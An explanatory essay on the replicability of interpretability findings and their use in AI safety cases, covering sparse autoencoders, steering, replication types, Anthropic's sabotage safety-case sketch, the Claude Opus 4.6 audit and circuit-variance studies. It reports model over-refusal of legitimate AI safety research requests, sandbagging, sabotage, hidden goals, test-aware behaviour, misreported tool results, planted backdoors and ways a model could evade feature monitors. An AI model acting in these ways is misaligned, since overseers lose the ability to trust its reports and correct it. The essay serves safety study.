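# When an Interpretability Result Fails to Replicate: Consequences for AI Safety Arguments

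## Interpretability findings, safety cases and kinds of replication

Large language models are neural networks whose settings, called parameters, are determined by training on huge amounts of text rather than chosen by programmers. Nobody can tell from the parameters alone why a model gives one answer and not another. Interpretability research tries to find out by examining what happens inside the network while it runs. An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens there, for instance that a certain pattern in a model's internal numbers represents deception. Developers increasingly cite such findings when they argue that a model is safe to release, so it matters whether a finding holds up when somebody repeats the study.

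### From activations to a finding

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single unit of the network tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many of the numbers. They call such a direction a feature. They also assume that a model can represent more features than there are numbers in the list, as long as only a few features are active at once. Both assumptions are useful but unsettled. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that some models represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures.

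A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that rests on these assumptions. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations *x* as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes the rebuilt activations towards the real ones and penalises total feature activity, so that most *f* values are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35% that the dictionary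 did not capture.

One of their features shows how researchers get from activations to a stated finding. The researchers gave the model a short Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". When the SAE decomposed the activations at that point, one of the roughly one million features in the smallest dictionary was active almost continuously. The feature also responded to the same misspelling in two other programming languages, but not in ordinary English. It responded to division by zero and invalid inputs too, even without a misspelling. The researchers therefore interpreted it as a feature for errors in code.

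Up to that point, the researchers had only a correlation. They then forced the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, and the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they held it at minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model printed what the code would have output without the fault. The finding is that this feature represents a broad variety of coding errors and influences what the model writes about them. The researchers did not claim that it covers all coding errors, and suspected that other features cover the rest.

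Templeton and colleagues could check fairly well that when a feature was strongly active, its concept was present in the text. They had much more trouble checking that the feature becomes active whenever the concept is present. A safety argument that infers the absence of deception from an inactive deception feature depends on this second claim.

Forcing a feature up or down is one form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. A careful steering study includes a control condition, such as steering with an unrelated vector, to show what would happen if the claimed mechanism played no part. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can instead use a probe. They label texts by whether they contain the concept, then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A successful probe shows that the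 information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a probe's result as a hypothesis that an intervention still needs to confirm.

Some findings concern a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. If they take them from a prompt about the capital of Italy, insert them into a prompt about the capital of France, and the answer moves from Paris to Rome, the components they copied from carry the relevant information. And because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model, researchers also test their methods on model organisms, models that someone has deliberately trained to have a known flaw. (Biologists use the phrase for a species that many laboratories study in depth, and some interpretability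 researchers use it in that sense for a much-studied network.)

### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues in explicit steps, and from evidence, that using a system for a particular purpose is acceptably safe. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long relied on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives much the same definition for advanced AI and adds that the argument must be defensible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: an objective for the system, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for that argument, and a scope within which these hold. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

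A hypothetical example shows how interpretability can fit into a safety case. A developer's model, M, gives misleading answers to 40% of 500 prompts that give it an incentive to mislead the user. Researchers at the developer find a direction in M's activations that is active during those answers. Subtracting it lowers the rate to 10%, while subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length lowers it only to 39%. They conclude that the direction represents deception. The developer then builds a monitor for this direction, which raises no alerts during pre-release testing.

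| Component | Sketch by Buhl and colleagues | Invented case for M |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million | M does not deceive the people who oversee it |
| Argument | The system is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it attempts to | Deception in M activates a known direction; that direction stayed quiet in testing; so M is not deceptive |
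| Evidence | Capability evaluations, reports from outside testers, forecasts of later improvement | The steering study and the monitor's logs |
| Scope | One trained model, open to anyone with a free online account, up to a stated amount of improvement | This version of M, as a chat assistant in English |

A premise is a claim that the argument needs to reach its conclusion, such as "This direction represents deception." The case for M also needs the premise that M cannot deceive while the direction is inactive, and the steering study provides very little evidence about that. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Catching M lying while the monitor reads zero would defeat the claim, and a bug in the script that counted misleading answers would defeat the evidence. Even if the claim and evidence both hold, the inference from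 "inactive in testing" to "not deceptive in use" fails if the tests were nothing like real use.

### Four ways to repeat a study

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result holds. This covers several different exercises, and the terms for them are used inconsistently, so it is safer to describe what the second team did. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some disciplines use "reproducible" and "replicable" with opposite meanings. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a survey at a computing conference where only 32% of respondents said they could accurately distinguish the usual terms.

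The easiest replication is to rerun the developer's code. The team runs the developer's script on M with the same 500 prompts and looks for the drop from 40% to 10%. If the drop appears, it shows only that the code produces the published numbers, because any bug in the script will affect the rerun too. For example, if the script counts empty replies as honest and subtracting the vector makes M return empty replies, every rerun will reproduce the 10%.

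If the drop does not appear, the cause may be a practical problem with the code or hardware. Desai and colleagues report an attempt to run the code from 601 papers in computer systems research. It succeeded for 32% of the papers with little time and no help from the authors, and for only 54% with more time and the authors' help. Code that does run may still give different results on different hardware. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that running the same code on a different graphics processor changed several scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

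A team that reimplements the study writes its own code from the written description. This would probably expose the mistake about empty replies, since a new programmer has to decide again what counts as an honest answer. If the reimplementation succeeds, the drop in M does not depend on one script, and the description was complete enough to follow. A failure is harder to interpret, because either program may contain an error or the description may omit a setting that matters, and someone has to compare the two programs to find out which. Such failures are common, and Desai and colleagues cite a study of 255 papers in which independent reimplementation succeeded for 63.5%.

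Neither exercise tests whether the result depends on the particular prompts. To test that, a team repeats the study on M with new data or a new random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in an analysis, such as which prompts the researchers use to find the direction, where SAE training starts, and which unrelated vector serves as the control. If the drop appears again on 500 new prompts, the finding holds for M beyond the original 500. If it disappears, the developer measured a peculiarity of the original sample, and the premise loses its support even though nobody made a mistake.

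The seed matters much more for some results than for others. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tested maps between pairs of models, scoring how much of an effect each map could recover over five seeds that redrew the prompts, data splits and controls. For a map built from 16 prompts on refusing requests, the average score stayed between 99% and 108%. For one built from ten test questions, it ranged from 14% to 65%. A control result can also be a fluke. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), one control run switched off randomly chosen components of Pythia 1B, a small open research model, and gave a score of 36% against a baseline of 4%. Eight further seeds averaged 8%. For another model of similar size, the original control result was typical. The developer of M tried only one unrelated vector, so that vector's 39% could be luck.

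Last, a team can test the claim on another model, which the National Academies committee would call a test of whether the result generalises. If a second model, N, also has a direction whose removal reduces misleading answers, the finding applies beyond M and is more likely to hold for M's successor. M may still have such a direction even if N does not.

Defining "the same finding" in two models takes some work. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests that two mechanisms might match in their function, their position in the network, the stage of training at which they appear, their relations to other components, or their geometry. He then followed one simple mechanism, attention to the immediately preceding token, through nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia model. The mechanism emerged after roughly a thousand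 training steps in nearly every run, but its position in the network varied much more than its timing.

Even a model of the same design, trained again from a different random start, may not match the original. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports one retrained network that reached comparable accuracy with its specialised component in a different layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly concludes that copies of Pythia-14M that differ only in their starting parameters may reach the same capability by different mechanisms.

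Desai and colleagues rank replications by how much the second team changes, and propose that when two replications disagree, the one that changed more should generally take precedence. This seems right for a general scientific claim, but it can mislead in a safety case, which concerns one system. A null result on N should not outweigh a careful repetition on M itself.

### Failed measurements and failed interpretations

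Every finding about M consists of a measurement and an interpretation. For example, the measurement is that subtracting a certain vector lowers the rate of misleading answers from 40% to 10%, and the interpretation is that the vector represents deception. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) similarly distinguishes repeated experiments that yield an adequately similar outcome from those that only support the same interpretation. The second standard is often easier to meet.

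The measurement fails to replicate if a rerun does not reproduce the drop. A small change in the numbers is not necessarily serious. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that reran interpretability studies by AI research agents. In one study, the score changed from 0.66 to 0.72, but the circuit identified in the rerun overlapped with the original. In another, about how a model handles unanswerable questions, the measurement contradicted the interpretation, because switching off the supposedly crucial circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components.

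The interpretation can also be wrong when the measurement repeats perfectly. Suppose most of the 500 prompts tempted M by asking it to play a character, and the direction really represents speaking in someone else's voice. Subtracting it makes M drop the role, and with it most of the misleading answers. The 10% will come back on every rerun, in every reimplementation, and on new prompts written to the same recipe. But the monitor will miss lies M tells in its own voice, which are the ones the overseers care about. The National Academies committee illustrates the general point with arrows that land close together in the outer ring of a target, which are precise but inaccurate. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own deception-related features, noting that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. To catch such an error, a team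 needs a different experiment, such as one that includes lies outside role-play.

### Who can repeat the study

All but one of these exercises need access to the model's internals. Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary, and Anthropic withheld its size and some other details. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) set out to check the claims about Claude 3 Sonnet but could not examine its activations. They instead used an open model, Llama 3.1, with publicly available SAEs, and had to assume that different models learn similar features. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but found that the steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but it cannot settle whether the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet behaves as originally reported.

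Anyone who reviews a safety case faces the same obstacle. Buhl and colleagues expect an independent third party to examine the argument before decision-makers rely on it. That reviewer can look for gaps in the reasoning, but without the model's activations, the code and the data, they have to take the finding itself on trust. Anthropic has sketched a safety case that draws on interpretability, and the definition of a safety case does not prevent a developer from basing a premise on a finding that nobody outside the company has repeated.

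## How an interpretability finding becomes part of a safety argument

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. The one that relies on interpretability shows how many separate claims a developer has to establish before a finding about a model's internals can support a conclusion about safety. It is written from the point of view of a developer whose experiments have gone well, and all its evidence is imaginary. Its author thinks none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk.

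That risk is sabotage by the model. The model could harm an organisation over many separate interactions, for example by inserting subtle vulnerabilities into the organisation's code. It could behave differently in tests than in real use, either by hiding a capability (sandbagging) or by making its motives look more harmless than they are. It could also undermine safety work the developer gives it, such as monitoring other models. The sketch assumes that the developer's tests have not ruled out any of these abilities. A model with these abilities could distort the tests that would normally show it to be safe, so the developer looks for evidence inside the model instead.

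### The steps of Anthropic's sketch

The sketch makes two main claims. C1.1 is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering a monitor on its features and a close analysis of the session. C1.2 is that the developer would catch the model if it changed its apparent abilities or motives depending on whether it was being tested.

In S1.1, the developer trains feature dictionaries on every layer of the model. Researchers list concepts that bear on sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and look for matching features. To do this, they have a weaker model, which raised no alarms in the sabotage tests, label every feature. They also watch which features become active when they instruct or steer the stronger model to misbehave. In S1.2, they review the candidate features by hand. A feature of moderate concern, such as deception, matters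 only if it is active often. A feature of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in innocent use that a single activation justifies ending the session.

The monitor is the first of three mitigations (M1.1). It ends any session in which a high-concern feature becomes active. If that happens more than a few times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

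M1.2 supports C1.2. Researchers run the same test twice, introducing it once as an unmonitored conversation with a real person and once as a pre-release test. Each time, they steer features related to truth so that the model behaves as if the introduction were true. A sandbagging model should score higher on dangerous tasks in the "unmonitored" version. In the imagined results, the tested model does not score higher in that version, and it never takes a planted opportunity to misbehave.

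M1.3 prohibits using the features in training. If training penalised the model for activating a deception feature, the model might learn to deceive without activating it, and the monitor would miss the deception.

Four validations must show that this works. V1.1 tests whether dangerous reasoning reliably activates the chosen features. The developer builds three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. Some of the features must activate whenever an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in benign situations, and switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour.

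The sketch offers two ways to run this check. The developer can validate the features by learning them once, from the model as it was before its training as an assistant, and testing those same features on organisms derived from it. This works only if later training leaves the features' meanings intact. Alternatively, the developer can validate the pipeline by repeating the whole search for features from scratch on each organism, without knowing how its makers trained it. This takes more work but does not need stable features. However, it is in effect a replication on other models, so it shows only that the method found the right features in those three models, and the developer has to assume that it also found them in the model for release.

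V1.2 deals with features the dictionary might have missed. Researchers estimate how few training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in one context) and how many repetitions a dictionary needs to learn a feature. They then train the dictionary on enough data to capture such a backdoor. They reason that a deliberately designed backdoor needs fewer examples than accidental misalignment, so a dictionary that captures the first should also capture the second. V1.3 tests the truth features by observing when they are active and by steering them.

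V1.4 tests the whole procedure by having a red team build misaligned models, which a blue team tries to catch with the full pipeline. The red team knows the pipeline but not the specific features, and has to explain how each flaw could plausibly arise in training. In the sketch, the blue team catches every model.

The hypothetical developer of M did very little of this, and built no model organisms at all.

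Even the full version has weaknesses, and Anthropic lists many of them. A feature for harmful plans would probably be active whenever the model writes about Voldemort. Whether a feature is dangerous may depend on the circuit it takes part in. Representations may change over a long conversation until the monitor no longer detects them. The model organisms may not resemble misalignment that arises in other ways, which would weaken both V1.1 and V1.4. The contest also lacks a clear winning condition, because the blue team might lose a round, improve its method and then win every later round against organisms that resemble the ones it has seen.

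The sketch relies only on the claim that certain detectors respond to certain kinds of reasoning, not on the claim that SAE features correctly describe how the model computes. This makes the argument sturdier, because a developer can defend it without settling what features really are. But the argument then depends almost entirely on how realistic the model organisms are.

### What the Opus 4.6 audit measured

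Actual audits have been more modest than the sketch, which assumed dictionaries for all layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, before the model's release in February 2026, researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, using a version of the model from partway through its later training. They then checked that the SAE rebuilt the activations of other versions about equally well, with a similar number of active features. This is good evidence that the dictionary still fits, but a feature's meaning could change even if the dictionary fits well.

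They also used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces a particular output. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a copy of the model trained to turn activations into written descriptions.

In the most instructive case, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had misreported the result to deceive. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this result outcompeted the tool's answer when the model wrote its reply.

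The innocent explanation covers only the moment when the model wrote the number. Right after that, features for deception and deliberate error became active. The activation oracle described this point as the start of a deceptive response. When the researchers let the model continue the conversation in the user's place, it expressed doubt that the output was really 491. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report started with the earlier calculation, but that the model then represented it as misleading.

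The behavioural tests had already established, without interpretability, that the model misreports tool results. But the claim that the misreport did not begin as deception rests almost entirely on the attribution graph. If the graph is wrong, the more worrying explanation, that it did begin as deception, is possible again.

In other cases the internal evidence mattered less. The model refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, down from around 60% for earlier Claude models. Features for harmful and deceptive content were active on one such request, which suggested that the model was mistaking it for misuse. That explanation would be plausible without the features, because the researchers had already found that the requests tended to resemble attempts at misuse and that simple rewording often avoided the refusals.

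Anthropic also monitored features related to evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model is treating its input as a test. One class of these features produced true positives in about one in every 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. The researchers used it to find several kinds of training task that made the model suspicious, including a long, emotionally intense conversation and a task involving a database that nobody had set up. The model usually wrote down its suspicion, so a person could have confirmed most of this by reading the transcripts, but finding the right ones would have taken longer.

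Researchers also examined which features' activity changed most between successive versions of the model and found nothing especially worrying. The same method had earlier shown a dramatic rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness on alignment tests. That result makes the later one somewhat more informative, because it shows that the method can detect at least one kind of problem.

The evidence on sandbagging shows where interpretability could add the most. A Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the ones it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. They also checked roughly 200 tasks for any on which later versions of the model did worse, and found eight. Anthropic acknowledges that both checks could miss subtle sandbagging if the model never writes about it. Steering against evaluation awareness and refusal did not significantly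 change the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, which counts against hidden sandbagging on those questions. But they were not the dangerous-capability tests, so this result only partly addresses the concern about subtle sandbagging.

### Written descriptions of activations, and how researchers checked them

The activation oracle raises the question of why anyone should believe its descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same tool under another name, and reports its use in the Opus 4.6 audit.

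A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the other tries to rebuild *h* from *z* alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

AR is the part that rebuilds the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the real ones. This objective does not require the description *z* to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. The descriptions still contain errors. For instance, a description may wrongly say that a passage about a historical dynasty mentions a specific king. The researchers therefore look for themes and give more weight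 to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more often correct.

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each case by other methods. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had read the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Following this lead, they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

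These checks differ in strength. The system card also reports that an SAE feature for Russia became active on the same early word where the description mentioned Russia. This agreement is useful, but both tools interpret the same model's activations, so a misleading pattern there could affect both. The champagne test avoids this problem because it uses only the model's replies. The faulty training data would explain the behaviour well even if every description were wrong, so by that stage the conclusion no longer depended on the tool.

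Evaluation awareness is much harder to check, because nobody can observe directly whether a model is treating an input as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether their measurements changed in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the inputs to be more realistic. This is reasonable support for comparing large sets of transcripts, but weaker support for a claim about any single transcript, where an invented detail could change the conclusion.

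The same study reports that, in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the tool found signs of reasoning about grading that the model had not put into words. This gave auditors a lead, absent from the visible text, to pursue in the training transcripts.

### From the audit to an overall judgement of risk

A system card reports many separate tests, and somebody still has to combine them into a judgement. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* does this for Opus 4.6 and concludes that the risk of the model substantially contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage is "very low but not negligible". Three of its claims concern hidden goals:

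1. The company's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

A fourth claim is that the model's limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards. Anthropic does not consider any of the first three claims sufficient by itself.

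Interpretability contributes to the second and third claims. Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of the model's internals. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught a dangerous goal active in many contexts. It does not think the work would have caught misbehaviour confined to contexts the researchers did not examine. This claim is far weaker than C1.1, which covers every kind of dangerous reasoning that occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome.

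In practice, the closest thing to the sketch's contest is a series of exercises in which auditors searched for flaws deliberately planted in other Claude models. In one, an automated method that relied on the models' behaviour found 7 of 10 flaws. One of the three it missed, a passive form of sandbagging on research, was relevant to the sabotage risks in the report. Most of these exercises used weaker models, and Anthropic had not fully repeated them with its newest tools or on its most capable models. The exercises support the audit as a whole more than its interpretability component.

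METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the unredacted report and asked the company more than two dozen follow-up questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion and the second claim, but marks the third as "Uncertain". METR suspected that the model could recognise many of the tests as artificial. It also pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

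The assessment that missed those behaviours included the interpretability work. This does not contradict what Anthropic claimed for that work, since the company had allowed for misbehaviour in contexts it had not examined. But it does suggest that finding no problems inside a model should add only a little confidence to the third claim. Weeks of uneventful public use seem to have reassured METR at least as much as the interpretability work did.

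Anthropic plans to give interpretability a larger role. METR's (2025) list of the kinds of evidence behind the company's pilot report on an earlier model included an alignment audit and trials with model organisms, but not interpretability as a separate category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a plan for systematic assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The plan applies to models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The same document's industry-wide recommendations for preventing sabotage mention restrictions, code review, capability tests, monitoring, and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, but not interpretability. This is one company's practice and is not evidence that other developers build their safety arguments in the same way.

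### Five roles for a finding

Across the sketch, the audit and the risk report, findings play five roles. Removing a finding and seeing what remains of the conclusion shows which role that finding plays.

| Role | Example | Does the conclusion stand without the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole support | The attribution graph behind the claim that the misreported 491 did not begin as deception | No |
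| One necessary premise among several | The truth features in Anthropic's sketch, which C1.2 needs as well as capability tests and planted opportunities | No, even if every other premise holds |
| Corroboration | The SAE feature for Russia in the language-switching case | Yes, with slightly less confidence |
| Validation of another test | Steering against evaluation awareness, to check whether behavioural tests predict real use | The test results remain, but there is less reason to trust them |
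| Alarm | The features that led researchers to suspicious training tasks | Yes, if the follow-up produced its own evidence |

A developer who writes that several lines of evidence support a conclusion has not said which are necessary and which only corroborate it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* is clearer about its main categories of evidence. It says that prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability limits all carry weight for most of the risks it considers, and that a substantial change in any of them could raise the risk substantially. However, interpretability is only one part of the alignment findings, and the report does not give it a separate weight.

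The role of a finding can also change without a new experiment. When researchers use a monitor as an alarm, they can tolerate false alarms because they check each alert against other evidence. The alerts only have to be right often enough to justify the time spent investigating. If the developer of M then treats a month without alerts as proof that M did not deceive anyone, the monitor becomes a premise of the safety argument, which now depends on it detecting nearly all deception. The successful investigations in the Opus 4.6 audit do not show that a monitor can do this, because each began with something researchers had already noticed.

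### How much weight should interpretability carry?

Critics doubt that interpretability can support a safety argument at all. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking individual molecules. Its central argument is that a large model's terabytes of parameters probably cannot be compressed into an explanation a person can grasp, perhaps a paragraph long, without leaving out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a paragraph were enough, the model could presumably have been far simpler.

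The commentary also cites disappointing results. A Google DeepMind team spent months analysing Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was deprioritising SAEs.

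The compression argument is strong against anyone who promises a complete explanation of a model. It is weaker against a detector for one concept, which can be useful without explaining much. C1.1 requires the monitor to catch every route to serious harm, including routes that none of the three model organisms took, so the point about unusual cases counts directly against it. That point hardly affects the case for an alarm, which is worth having even if it misses a lot.

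The commentary's historical complaint, that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent", has held up less well. A year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described a real defect in a frontier model's training data that their tool had helped them find. They also report that automated auditors with the tool were better than baselines at finding the cause of a model organism's misalignment. These results come from the company that built the tool, and its researchers chose which case studies to present. Still, readers can understand what a faulty dataset is and why it matters without accepting any particular view of features.

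The critics' own proposal would not avoid the problem of replication either. The commentary recommends representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many units instead of tracing individual components. The commentary's author has worked on the method and reports using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. But a claim that some pattern represents honesty is also an interpretability finding, and it can fail in the same ways. The steering vectors in the Opus 4.6 audit came from a similar approach, in which researchers subtracted activations on one set of prompts from activations on another. This did not require a detailed account of the mechanism, but the resulting vectors still had to represent the concepts they were labeled with.

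Those who defend interpretability as one layer among several need much less from it. Anthropic compares this with judging whether a person is lying, where we use several kinds of evidence at once because neuroscience cannot yet rule out a lie. The company accepts that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. The two sides are therefore closer on the present value of interpretability than the commentary's title suggests, since neither thinks that interpretability can certify a model today.

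They disagree more about whether the extra layer adds much. Several imperfect layers give good protection if they tend to fail in different situations. A behavioural test and an examination of training data probably fail in different situations, but an SAE, an activation oracle and an attribution graph may fail together. All three interpret the same model's activations and may share assumptions about how it represents concepts, so counting them as three layers could overstate the evidence.

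Developers are likely to face growing pressure to rely on interpretability tools. Anthropic describes the possibility that a model recognises its tests as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, and expects it to remain a significant one. Arguments that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous also get weaker as models become more capable. If behavioural tests and limited capability both become weaker evidence of safety, interpretability findings that now only support a safety argument could become necessary to it, even if they are no more reliable than before.

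## When the same analysis, run again, gives a different mechanism

A circuit or feature found in a model is an estimate, though researchers usually report it as a fact about the model. They find it by running a procedure on a sample of prompts, with one random seed and one set of settings. With other prompts, another seed or a different setting, they may get a different answer even though the model has not changed. A developer who bases a safety argument on one run needs to know how large this variation is, and researchers seldom report it.

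### From prompts to a circuit

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still a standard test subject. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To find the components responsible, researchers pair each clean prompt like this one with a corrupted prompt that has the same structure but three unrelated names, so "Mary" is no longer the right continuation.

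They then treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, which process each token's activations separately. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The score of an edge *e* is the change in the model's answer when that edge alone carries what it would have carried on the corrupted prompt:

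$$S(e) = Y(x, a_e^{\text{corrupted}}) - Y(x, a_e^{\text{clean}})$$

Here *x* is the clean prompt, *a* stands for the activations the edge carries, and *Y* measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If *Y* falls a lot, the edge mattered.

Computing this exactly means running the model again for every edge and every prompt. Attribution patching estimates it instead:

$$S(e) \approx (a_e^{\text{corrupted}} - a_e^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_e} Y$$

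The last term is the gradient, the rate at which *Y* changes when the activations change slightly. The method is fast because one gradient calculation covers all the edges. However, the method assumes that *Y* changes at a constant rate between the clean activations and the corrupted ones, which is often untrue in a neural network. A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two.

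Finally, researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges that score above a threshold. Those edges are the circuit. This last step can turn tiny differences in the scores into a large difference in the result, as an invented example with six edges shows:

| Edge | Average score, first sample of prompts | Average score, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Input → A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
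| A → output | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Input → B | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| B → output | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Input → C | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| C → output | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Suppose the threshold keeps the top four edges. The first sample gives a circuit that runs through A and B, and the second gives one that runs through A and C. A researcher might describe these as two different mechanisms, although no score changed by more than 0.04.

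The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Jaccard overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. The two circuits in the example share two of their six distinct edges, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. This low value may overstate their disagreement, because Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally and the two shared edges account for 74% of the first circuit's total score.

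### How much real circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B, and a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were the one with the names, choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, and completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions.

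They found large variation in the scores before applying any threshold. When they computed the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its average, so an edge can matter much more for one prompt than for another. When they approximated the scores with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation itself added a lot of noise.

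To see what this does to circuits, the researchers created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with some prompts appearing several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling. They ran the whole EAP-IG procedure on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also repeated the exercise with newly generated prompts, and with paraphrased prompts for two of the tasks. The average overlaps were:

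| Task and model | Resampled prompts | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama (instruction-trained) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama (instruction-trained) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb form, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb form, Llama (instruction-trained) | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

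The published averages are 0.56 for resampling, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The first two make the method look slightly better than it is, because they include a perfect 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb forms, where the circuit seems to have been a single edge. On the five rows that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

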